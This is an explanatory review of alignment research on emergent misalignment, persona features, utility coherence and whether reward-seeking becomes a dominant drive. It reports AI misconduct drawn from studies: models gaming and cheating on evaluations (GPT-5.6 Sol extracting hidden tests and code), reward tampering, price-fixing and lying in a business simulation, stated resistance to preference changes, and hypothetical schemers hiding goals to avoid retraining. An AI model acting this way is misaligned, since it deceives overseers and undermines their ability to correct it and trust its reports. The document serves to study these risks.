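The leading explanation for the spread is that training strengthens a general character. Before a model becomes an assistant, its developers train it to predict text, including stories and forum posts, which requires it to represent many kinds of people. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies characters who would give such answers, because that is an easy way to make the answers more probable, and that this also brings out the characters' other traits.

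Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of them active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then changed these features one at a time and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

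The strongest feature, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made the original model misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. It rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment on the usual questions. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. The reasoning models sometimes described their role, for example as a "bad boy".

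Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Increasing a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they could use the features to return misaligned models to nearly normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

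Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, developed this into a general account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that an AI assistant is best understood as a character, the Assistant, that the underlying network simulates. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the response it contains, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

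Suppose the network gives a 99% probability to a helpful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful Assistant leaves a security hole in 5% of its programs and the malicious one in 50%. Each insecure program in training then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so three of them raise the probability of a malicious Assistant from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. If the user asked for a security hole, both Assistants would supply it, so the probabilities stay the same. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and it needs many more than three examples, but the calculation explains why training on the same code leads to broader malice in one case and not in the other. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

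### Personas and shards

The persona account and shard theory agree that training strengthens whatever produced the trained behaviour, and neither implies that a model will pursue reward as such. A participant in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thought that connecting shard theory to personas was a clear next step.

The two accounts differ over where a drive comes from. In Turner and Pope's story, reward builds the baby's drive toward juice from a reflex. In the persona account, most of the drive exists before fine-tuning starts, as part of a character the model learned from text. The o3-mini results favour the persona account on this point, because rewards for bad car advice carry no information about how to be malicious on other subjects, so the model must have learned that earlier.

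The two accounts also differ on what a trigger should activate. If the fish recipes had built a separate habit, the model would put poison in seafood but otherwise behave normally when the sea came up. Instead, it gave harmful answers about boredom and money. Dubiński and colleagues' other triggers also activated misbehaviour on subjects far from the training examples. These results support the idea that fine-tuning strengthened a character.

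But the simplest persona account doesn't predict triggers. If training had changed a single Assistant character, the change should be visible in every context, but in the mixing experiments it was almost invisible without a cue. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in some contexts. This is much closer to shard theory, except that the context activates a whole set of attitudes, which is larger than a typical shard.

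Training also seems to change several traits in a model rather than move it along a single scale from good to evil. Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different bad data misbehaved in different ways. Those trained on code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice gave more harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any of these models' pattern of misbehavior. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* adds that a misaligned model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. A thoroughly malicious character would have little reason to refuse, so the old drive against helping with harm apparently survives alongside the new ones.

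The Hitler experiment is hard to explain with the persona account. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters gives no reason to expect Hitler, but it shares several words with the instruction used in training. The result is easier to explain if drives spread through shared features. This may also explain the broader cases, since an insecure program and a cruel remark could share the feature of being something a villain would produce. If so, personas are an important kind of feature along which drives spread, and nothing has to be added to the update rule.

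Jose and Stastny's main experiment tests the persona account more directly. Marks and colleagues expect statements about the Assistant to shape its character as examples do. They cite a model trained on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin answers in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German. So Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described gaming the tests as compatible with good behaviour, and then let it learn to game them.

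The documents led the model to say, when asked, that it approved of gaming, and to hold to that view in debate. But learning to game still made it misaligned, and more so than a model that hadn't read the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the four highest scores would all come from the runs that used them.

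In a further experiment, documents that linked gaming with particular ethical stances did lead the model to adopt those stances once it had learned to game. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the association between cheating and bad character. The persona account can explain this if the old association was too strong, but it didn't predict that the documents would make matters worse. The result also shows that a model's stated attitude may reveal little about which drives training will strengthen.

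These experiments counted bad answers. None tested whether a drive was bounded by offering a model more and more of something it wanted. The persona account gives some reason for optimism, because characters drawn from human writing may have human limits. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment rather than from alien drives. But ambition often has no limit, and the characters in the training text include fictional machines. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, the standard example of an unbounded goal.

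It is also unclear whether all of a model's goals belong to a character it simulates. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximize profit in a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied to suppliers in negotiations. An ambitious human manager might do the same, so the behaviour fits the persona account. But Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying network could have goals of its own. Long training on difficult tasks might build such goals, and the limits of human characters would not apply to them.

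## Whether language models grow more coherent as they grow more capable

If growing capability merges an agent's drives, more capable language models should act more as if they had one ranking of outcomes. Researchers can check this because developers release models in many sizes. Two prominent studies seem to disagree. In one, larger models chose more consistently between described outcomes. In the other, larger models made fewer mistakes on hard questions, but their remaining mistakes were no more consistent.

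### Fitting utilities to choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". A model may answer differently each time, so they usually repeated each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. They then calculated the percentage of the time that each model chose one outcome in a pair over the other.

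They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the percentages. Their statistical model gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how much the utility fluctuates between answers. To compare outcomes $x$ and $y$, it divides the difference between their averages by their combined fluctuation:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. It is 50% when $d$ is 0 and about 98% when $d$ is 2.

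In one of their examples, GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 but chose $10,000 over the car. Suppose the fitted utilities are 0.2 for $1,000, 1 for the car and 1.6 for $10,000, each with a variance of 0.08. The square root in the formula is then 0.4, so the model should choose the car over $1,000 about 98% of the time, and $10,000 over the car about 93% of the time. It should also choose $10,000 over $1,000 more than 99.9% of the time, even though that comparison was not used in the fit. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and the fit predicts them from only 1,000 numbers, a utility and a variance for each outcome.

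A model therefore "has a utility function" if numbers fitted to some of its choices predict the others. It may still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) adds that a model answering with a single token always follows a standard economic model of choice, because the softmax turns its scores into probabilities. Any single question will yield something like utilities, so the informative finding is that an outcome keeps roughly the same utility when the alternative changes.

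Mazeika and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. In more capable models, the fitted utilities predicted held-back choices more accurately. These models were also more decisive and produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

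Larger models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. The utility they gave a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

### What a forced choice can hide

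When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whether "A" was the money or the car. Critics took such order effects as a sign that the preferences were weak. Mazeika and colleagues replied in an appendix that always choosing "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick something. Counting these answers as a 50–50 split made the fitted utilities much more accurate across many models.

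That is good evidence that the order effects don't destroy the ranking. It doesn't show that the model is indifferent, because a constant pull toward the first option would give the same results if strong preferences could overcome it. The model might also have one of Thornley's preferential gaps between the car and the money. An indifferent model should switch to the money at slightly more than $3,000, whereas a model with a gap would keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums. The published example jumps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000, so it fits both. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) compares graded versions of one outcome with a fixed alternative, which is a better design for finding gaps.

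The coherence arguments concern whether an agent has to rank every option. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that a model does rank them all, but their method records a missing ranking between two options as a tie.

A model may also misread the question. One critic found that GPT-4o mini preferred receiving $30 to a saved life. The critic suggested that the model was judging which would be more surprising good news, since people save lives all the time. When the critic reversed the options, the model chose the saved life with a probability of 99.999%.

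### Changes of format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These trivial changes of format often shifted a model's answers, on average, by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

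They also asked the models to judge job application letters written in different cultural tones. Requiring an explanation before the rating clearly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach also changed the results on three.

Mazeika and colleagues had run similar checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and found their utilities stable. The models' rankings of outcomes correlated strongly with the originals when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long extracts of software work. Both these results and Khan and colleagues' can be right, because a correlation ignores any shift that affects every outcome equally. If a new format raised every rating by 0.2, the ranking would stay the same, but Khan and colleagues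 would record a large change.

The two teams differ more seriously over whether GPT-4o values some nationalities above others. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to different numbers of lives and concluded that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" in every comparison, but favoured some countries over others when they removed that option.

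Khan and colleagues conclude that preferences for saving people of one nationality over another come largely from forcing the model to choose. But the model could also have learned to give the neutral answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it may deny these preferences when asked outright. A weak preference that only broke ties between equal numbers of lives wouldn't produce a ten-to-one ratio in how the model values them. Researchers could test this by offering the neutral answer in a choice between one Japanese life and five American ones. A model that valued everyone equally would save the five, while one that had only learned to sound impartial might still answer "no preference". The model can't decline to choose in any of the checks that Mazeika and colleagues describe.

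*Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" when they face a moral dilemma. It leaves those answers out of the ranking but reports how often they occur. The share of "Depends" answers may be as important as the ranking for judging whether drives have merged, because a model with context-activated drives has good reason to answer "Depends".

### Many rankings in one network

Rising consistency could mean that a model's drives are merging, or that larger models have learned a clearer picture of what people usually prefer. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models become more alike as the models grow, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the cause. Models that each merged their own drives would have less reason to arrive at similar rankings.

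Another of their experiments gives further reason to doubt that the ranking is a property of the whole network. They had Llama 3.3 70B play American politicians and fitted utilities to its choices in each role. The correlation was 0.98 between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 between those for Sanders and Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce quite different rankings depending on a sentence in the prompt. The ranking found without such a sentence may belong to the assistant character that the model plays by default.

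The fitted utilities also give a hint about boundedness. For numbers of lives and amounts of wellbeing, Mazeika and colleagues found that the curve

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

fits closely, where $N$ is the quantity and $a$ and $b$ are constants. This is the logarithmic form from the cleaning-robot example, which has no point of satisfaction. However, they excluded cases in which the curve fitted badly, and a good fit over the amounts they tried doesn't show whether the value levels off beyond them.

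Reassuringly, the larger models tended to dislike outcomes that would give them coercive power. Less reassuringly, they were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, especially large ones, which resembles how Turner's imagined AI protects its drive toward diamonds. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this is a pattern in the models' stated preferences and doesn't show that present models resist such changes.

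### From preferences to conduct

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they express with their decisions in concrete scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues say their own method mainly measures stated preferences.

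Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided tedious work and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They favoured tasks whose ideal answers resembled their own free writing. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. This supports the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, and is better evidence because the models had to do what they chose. The choices were still between single tasks, so they don't show whether a model would pursue one of these preferences through a long series of actions.

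Other work finds a looser connection between preferences and conduct. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies and notes that choices also vary with the persona and the reasoning settings.

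A model could therefore have a very consistent ranking that has little influence on its work. If models' drives merged into one goal as they became more capable, a model's ranking should increasingly predict how hard it tries as well as what it says.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence through failure. They asked whether models fail because they consistently pursue something other than the intended goal, or because they behave like "a hot mess" and pursue nothing in particular. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split the error into two parts:

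$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model fails the same way every time, to 1, when its failures have no pattern.

Their coding tasks show how the measure works. A program scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If a share $p$ of the runs pass, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the error is $1-p$. Dividing the variance by the error leaves $p$, so for a single test the error-incoherence equals the pass rate.

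| Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

With many tests, error-incoherence can distinguish two models with the same overall score. It is 0 for a model that always passes half the tests and always fails the other half, and 0.5 for a model that passes each test in half of its runs.

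Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps toward the minimum of a mathematical function.

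Their most robust finding is that, in every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate, so the arithmetic in the table can't easily explain the difference.

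The effect of size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion weights, the errors of larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In the small imitation networks, bias fell much faster than variance as size increased, meaning that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

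Hägele and colleagues also cite an earlier survey with 15 participants. Four made a list of 60 AI models, organisms, people and institutions, five ranked the entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. The entries that seemed more intelligent tended to seem less coherent. This result reflects the impressions of only 11 raters, and how a company compares with a worm depends heavily on what the raters took coherence to mean.

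Averaging several answers reduces variance but doesn't change bias. If the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25, averaging ten answers cuts the error-incoherence from 50% to 9%. An agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with nine alternatives, so Hägele and colleagues expect random errors to persist in agents that act in the world. They infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

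### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The table supports this objection, since a model's errors on a single test become more "incoherent" as it improves.

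One of the researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" in its definition. The researcher argued that the nearly perfect model would still be less dangerous than one whose errors were mostly bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one run to the next. That holds for errors that a test can detect, but a model with a hidden goal might answer every test question correctly, leaving no errors to analyse.

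RobertM also thought that the paper emphasized the few cases in which larger models were more incoherent, and that most results showed coherence staying the same or improving with size. In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which seems fair. Two of the clearest cases of rising incoherence come from the survey and from networks of at most 5 million weights, and neither is strong evidence about the largest language models.

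*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length. On many questions, a short argument may make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one could support any of them. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This explanation also fits the comparison within questions. It is less convincing for software repairs, where the model has no list of answers to choose from and a long series of actions gives it more chances to go wrong.

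Capable agents can become less coherent even as AI companies compete to make them more reliable on longer tasks, though one commenter found this suggestion odd. It is possible because the measure of coherence depends on how random the errors are, not on how many there are. If a model makes a random, fatal slip in 1% of its steps, it completes about 37% of 100-step tasks. If it slips in 0.1% of its steps, it completes about 90%, but the remaining failures are just as random.

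Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit on their result. Bias can arise because a network departs from its training objective, or because that objective departs from what the designers wanted. The researchers believe their tasks involved little of the second kind, and they worry that it would dominate wherever developers reward the wrong thing.

### Three kinds of consistency

Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's answers fit one ranking. Hägele and colleagues measured whether a model makes the same mistakes when it repeats a task. The claim that drives merge as capability grows is about whether an agent pursues one goal in every situation it meets. An agent can have any of these properties without the others, as three versions of the cleaning robot show.

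| Robot | Its answers to a questionnaire | Repeated attempts at one task | Its goal across situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about rubbish but often drops things | Fit one ranking | Vary | The same |
| Reliably helps staff by day and clears rubbish at night | Fit one ranking if asked by day | Alike | Changes |
| Cares only about rubbish, works skilfully and always ticks the first answer | Don't fit one ranking | Alike | The same |

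The second robot is the one shard theory describes, and both studies could fail to detect that it has two drives. Its answers would fit a utility function if researchers gave it the questionnaire in only one setting. Its error-incoherence would be 0 on any task where it made mistakes, because the same drive would control it every time. To detect both drives, researchers would have to compare how it behaves by day with how it behaves at night.

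Larger models can give more consistent answers and still make random errors in long tasks, and neither result shows whether their drives have merged. Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing this when they placed their questions after software logs and found the same ranking. But the logs were unrelated to the outcomes in the questions, so they contained little that would activate a competing drive. Changing the character the model plays had a far larger effect.

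### Agents with a long history

Several studies from 2026 follow agents through long tasks, where earlier events can change what the agent pursues. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put models in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximize profit. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they started from the records of weaker agents that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift.

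The agent's behavior changed even though its instructions stayed the same, which is stronger evidence of context dependence than a change in questionnaire answers. But the agent's goal came from a prompt, and drives learned in training might be harder to dislodge.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives some support to that possibility. Coding agents had to add features to software while obeying a constraint in their instructions. They broke some constraints much more readily than others, and one major factor was how well the constraint agreed with the model's own values. An agent that had only lost track of its instructions would break them regardless of its values, so some lasting preference seems to have influenced these agents. The other two factors were pressure from the surroundings and the amount of accumulated context, so the preference's influence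 varied with the circumstances.

*ContextEcho* (2026) examines 57 long programming sessions that real users agreed to share. Researchers copied each session's history at several points and asked the model test questions from each point. Even frontier models drifted from their usual assistant manner. A change of manner needn't involve a change of goal, but it shows that a test at the start of a session may not reflect how the model behaves hundreds of steps later.

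*Inherited Goal Drift* also warns that greater steadiness carries risks. An agent that loses its goal over a long task would have trouble carrying out a long deception, which currently provides some protection. Developers who train agents to keep their assigned goals may also make any unintended goal last longer.

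## Whether pursuit of reward is becoming the dominant drive

If one drive comes to dominate a trained agent, it will most likely be a drive toward reward, because working out what earns reward helps in every task. A drive toward looking successful to the grader has almost the same advantage. So if neither has come to dominate language models trained on very varied tasks, reward alone is unlikely to make a narrower drive dominant.

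### A proxy that works in every task

In December 2022, Chan argued that the more tasks an AI trains on, the fewer other proxies will match reward in all of them. If there are a million possible proxies, each with a 95% chance of matching reward in any given task, about 600,000 will match in all of 10 tasks, about 5,900 in all of 100, and almost certainly none in all of 1,000. An agent that pursues a proxy loses reward in tasks where the proxy doesn't match it, so training weakens the proxy's influence. Reward itself always matches, so Chan expected training to favour agents that represent reward and pursue it directly. His intuition came partly from image classifiers and similar systems, where rebalancing the training data and retraining usually removes many misleading correlations.

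This calculation covers only proxies that an agent pursues everywhere. A context-activated drive has to match reward only in the tasks that activate it. An agent with one drive for essays and another for software could earn as much reward in training as an agent that pursued reward itself, as long as neither drive interfered with the other's tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, describes the extreme case of a network that memorizes a good action for every training situation and never represents reward.

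But a general drive has another advantage, which is that every task can strengthen it. *Physics of RL* models this by sorting an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The average reward in a task is then

$$\bar r = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, $s_R$ is their average reward, and $s_L$ is the average reward of the other attempts. Let $\theta$ be the logit of $p$. If reward-seeking carries over completely between $N$ similar tasks, training changes $\theta$ in proportion to

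$$N\,p(1-p)(s_R - s_L)$$

Reward-seeking grows as long as it earns more reward than the alternative. It grows slowly at first because the agent rarely tries it ($p$ is small), and training can reinforce only what the agent tries. Meanwhile, the agent gets better at each task through ordinary practice, which raises $s_L$ and closes the gap in reward between the two.

Suppose reward-seeking attempts succeed 60% of the time, while ordinary attempts start at 20% and improve under the same kind of rule, with no carry-over between tasks. If 0.1% of attempts are reward-seeking at the start, training on a single task hardly changes that share before ordinary skill catches up, but training on about 540 tasks raises it to half by then. If the share starts at 1%, about 55 tasks are enough. *Physics of RL* calls this threshold number of tasks the critical diversity. In its simulations too, the rarer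 reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training has to be before it becomes dominant.

The result depends heavily on what carries over. An agent that wants to pass a programming test still has to program, so ordinary practice probably improves its reward-seeking attempts too. Reward-seeking would then become dominant more easily, because ordinary skill could never overtake it. But as one reader of the post pointed out, if reward-seeking adds nothing to the ordinary skill it uses, training won't favour it. *Physics of RL* describes its own assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and proposes measuring these quantities in language models built for the purpose. Until someone does, the argument shows how reward-seeking could come to dominate, but not that present training is varied enough for this to happen.

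### Developers as a second selection process

Byrnes replied to Chan that developers don't want models that exploit their graders. Developers choose the reward, the network and the training method, and can change any of these when a run goes wrong. Even if training within a run favours reward-seeking, developers' choices between runs would select against it.

Chan answered that developers need some way to tell that a run has gone wrong, usually another measure of performance. They would then be selecting for models that do well on the sum of the two measures, and a model could learn to pursue that sum too. He also doubted that most developers would keep a measure separate from training, since training on a measure is usually the best way to do well on it.

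Turner thought the first of these answers conflated training a model with choosing among trained models, which are very different processes. Training adjusts the weights at every step in whatever direction raises reward. A developer who trains 12 versions of a model and keeps the best supplies at most $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits of selection, which is far too little to build a drive toward the second measure.

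Turner also objected to inferring drives from selection alone. A sniper rifle would give a wolf an enormous advantage over other wolves, but no series of mutations leads to one. Likewise, training can't reinforce a way of getting reward that an agent never tries, as with the faraway drug in his 2022 essay. In the same discussion, he gave a roughly 2–5% chance that agents would decide mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that reward would have at least some weight for its own sake. So even in 2022 he thought a drive toward reward was fairly likely, but he doubted it would dominate.

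Byrnes added that if an AI can't reach its reward mechanism while it is immature, it might later avoid the mechanism because it predicts that it would get addicted, much as people refuse heroin in Udell's example. Chan agreed that reward-seeking wouldn't inevitably become the dominant drive, but he still thought this was quite likely by default.

Developers' corrections may also favour agents that hide what they want. In a post about different kinds of reward-seeker, Anders and Alex say the most likely kind cares only about reward in the current episode. But an agent that also cares about later episodes has a reason to behave well now, to avoid being retrained. Developers who discard every model they catch cheating would keep that one. Anders and Alex rate this outcome moderately likely, so Byrnes's second selection process could work as he describes and still make the problem harder to see.

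### Different motives with the same behaviour

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model. It considers what each possible drive would lead an AI to do in training, and how far those actions would help the drive keep its influence once the AI is in use. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, describes three kinds of motive that do well by this standard:

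- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or continued influence over the AI's behaviour, for its own sake.
- A schemer has some other long-term goal and seeks reward so that training will leave it in place.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower drives, such as hardcoding test answers and flattering users, that together earn as much reward as possible.

The kludge is closest to what shard theory describes. But all three, and any mixture of them, would game the same tests in training, so the reward gives no information about how much of each the AI has. The model therefore predicts that a well-trained AI will behave as if it sought reward, but not whether it has one dominant drive or hundreds of small ones.

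In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen suggests that one goal that applies in all contexts might prevail over a collection of goals because it is simpler and more situations reinforce it. A schemer also has one goal, but it has to work out each time that reward serves that goal. Training doesn't require this extra step, so the step might disappear, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker. Mallen expects real motives to be blurred rather than pure, and he thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, since inoculation prompting, for instance, could let well-meaning motives earn just as much reward.

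A model's mixture of drives affects how it behaves after training. Suppose a kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer have all learned to hardcode test answers, and a user asks each for business advice, where there are no tests. The kludge's drive to hardcode answers is inactive. The fitness-seeker may look for anything that could be grading it, and the schemer may look for anything that would increase its power. Mallen suspects that kludges are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and act less coherently in unusual circumstances.

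He describes an "honest test" that might expose one kind of fitness-seeker. Developers would give an AI real control of its weights and training inside an isolated container, truthfully tell it that it has this control, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wanted only reward in the current episode should do so if it believed the offer. One that wanted to stay in use would decline, because developers might stop using it if it accepted. If developers then trained against the models that accepted, they might only teach later models to distrust the offer, or produce models that want to stay in use.

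A dominant drive toward reward could still be bounded. If a task is graded pass or fail, a model that has passed can't earn any more from it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such drives to hunger. Natural selection made people care a great deal about food, yet most hunger is now fairly cheap to satisfy. Developers could likewise give an AI the reward it wants, so that it gains nothing by getting around them. This should work best when episodes are short. Mallen points out that if an AI regards its whole time in use as one episode, taking control from people becomes a much more plausible way to earn a high reward.

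### Turner's reassessment

By early 2026 models were cheating on tests so often that people asked Turner whether this refuted *Reward is not the optimization target*. He replied in an essay that was on his website, TurnTrout, by March 2026. He argues that the usual term, "reward hacking", covers both specification gaming and reward optimization, in which an AI tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. Turner had predicted only that reward optimization wouldn't become an AI's main motive, and he considers basically all the behavior researchers have observed to be specification gaming.

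Turner's main evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually toward modifying its own reward function. Turner says it did so 8 times in 33,000 trials. Even if the true count were ten times as high, the model would have left the function unchanged in more than 99% of trials. This is good evidence that the training didn't produce a strong drive to tamper, but weaker evidence about reward-seeking in general, because an AI can choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering with its reward function. Turner acknowledges that there are no experimental data on this, and that nobody can reliably test why an AI took an action.

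It is also sometimes hard to distinguish tampering from specification gaming. One reader mentioned an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. This could equally be tampering, because the AI changed how its result was measured, or specification gaming, because the timer only supplies an input to the reward calculation, as a camera might. Another reader thought the distinction made little practical difference, since an AI in ordinary use probably has no reward number to overwrite.

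*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes bad behaviour that a flawed reward reinforced in training from cheating on a task specified in the model's prompt. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other. Most evidence from evaluations is of cheating on tasks, so it doesn't by itself establish that reward taught the model to cheat.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, when he argued that a drive toward reward would have to form early in reinforcement learning, before an agent knew what reward was. This may be true of people, who learn to value friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so a model can think about reward during its first task. If the attempt succeeds, the update strengthens that thought along with the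 rest of what the model did. The training text also includes claims that smart AIs always pursue reward, and a model might act on that stereotype once it regards itself as a smart AI. Turner has also found models easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward-seeking model could probably produce one, perhaps just by telling it to prioritize reward.

He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. A credible published result would have to show a system that chooses more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, when it can't have both. The behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for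 example by deceiving the process that assigns it. A second prediction concerns whether such a result would hold for a model that had never read about AI, or whether other evidence would show that reinforcement alone was responsible.

This test is demanding. Even a model that chose reward over the task 60% of the time would fail. So would a model that studied every grader and produced whatever that grader would score highly, as long as it left the reward signal alone. If no system ever passes, Turner will have been right about reward in the literal sense, but models might still have a dominant drive to look successful.

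### How recent models treat their graders

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

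The cheating was common enough to make METR's main measurement useless. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

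These results show that the model often chose a passing score over the solution the task asked for, but they don't show why. METR's definition refers only to behaviour, so a collection of learned tricks could produce the same rate as a single drive toward reward. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate. That suggests some dependence on context, though a model might also have misunderstood what a task allowed. METR was mainly testing the model's capabilities, not its drives. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

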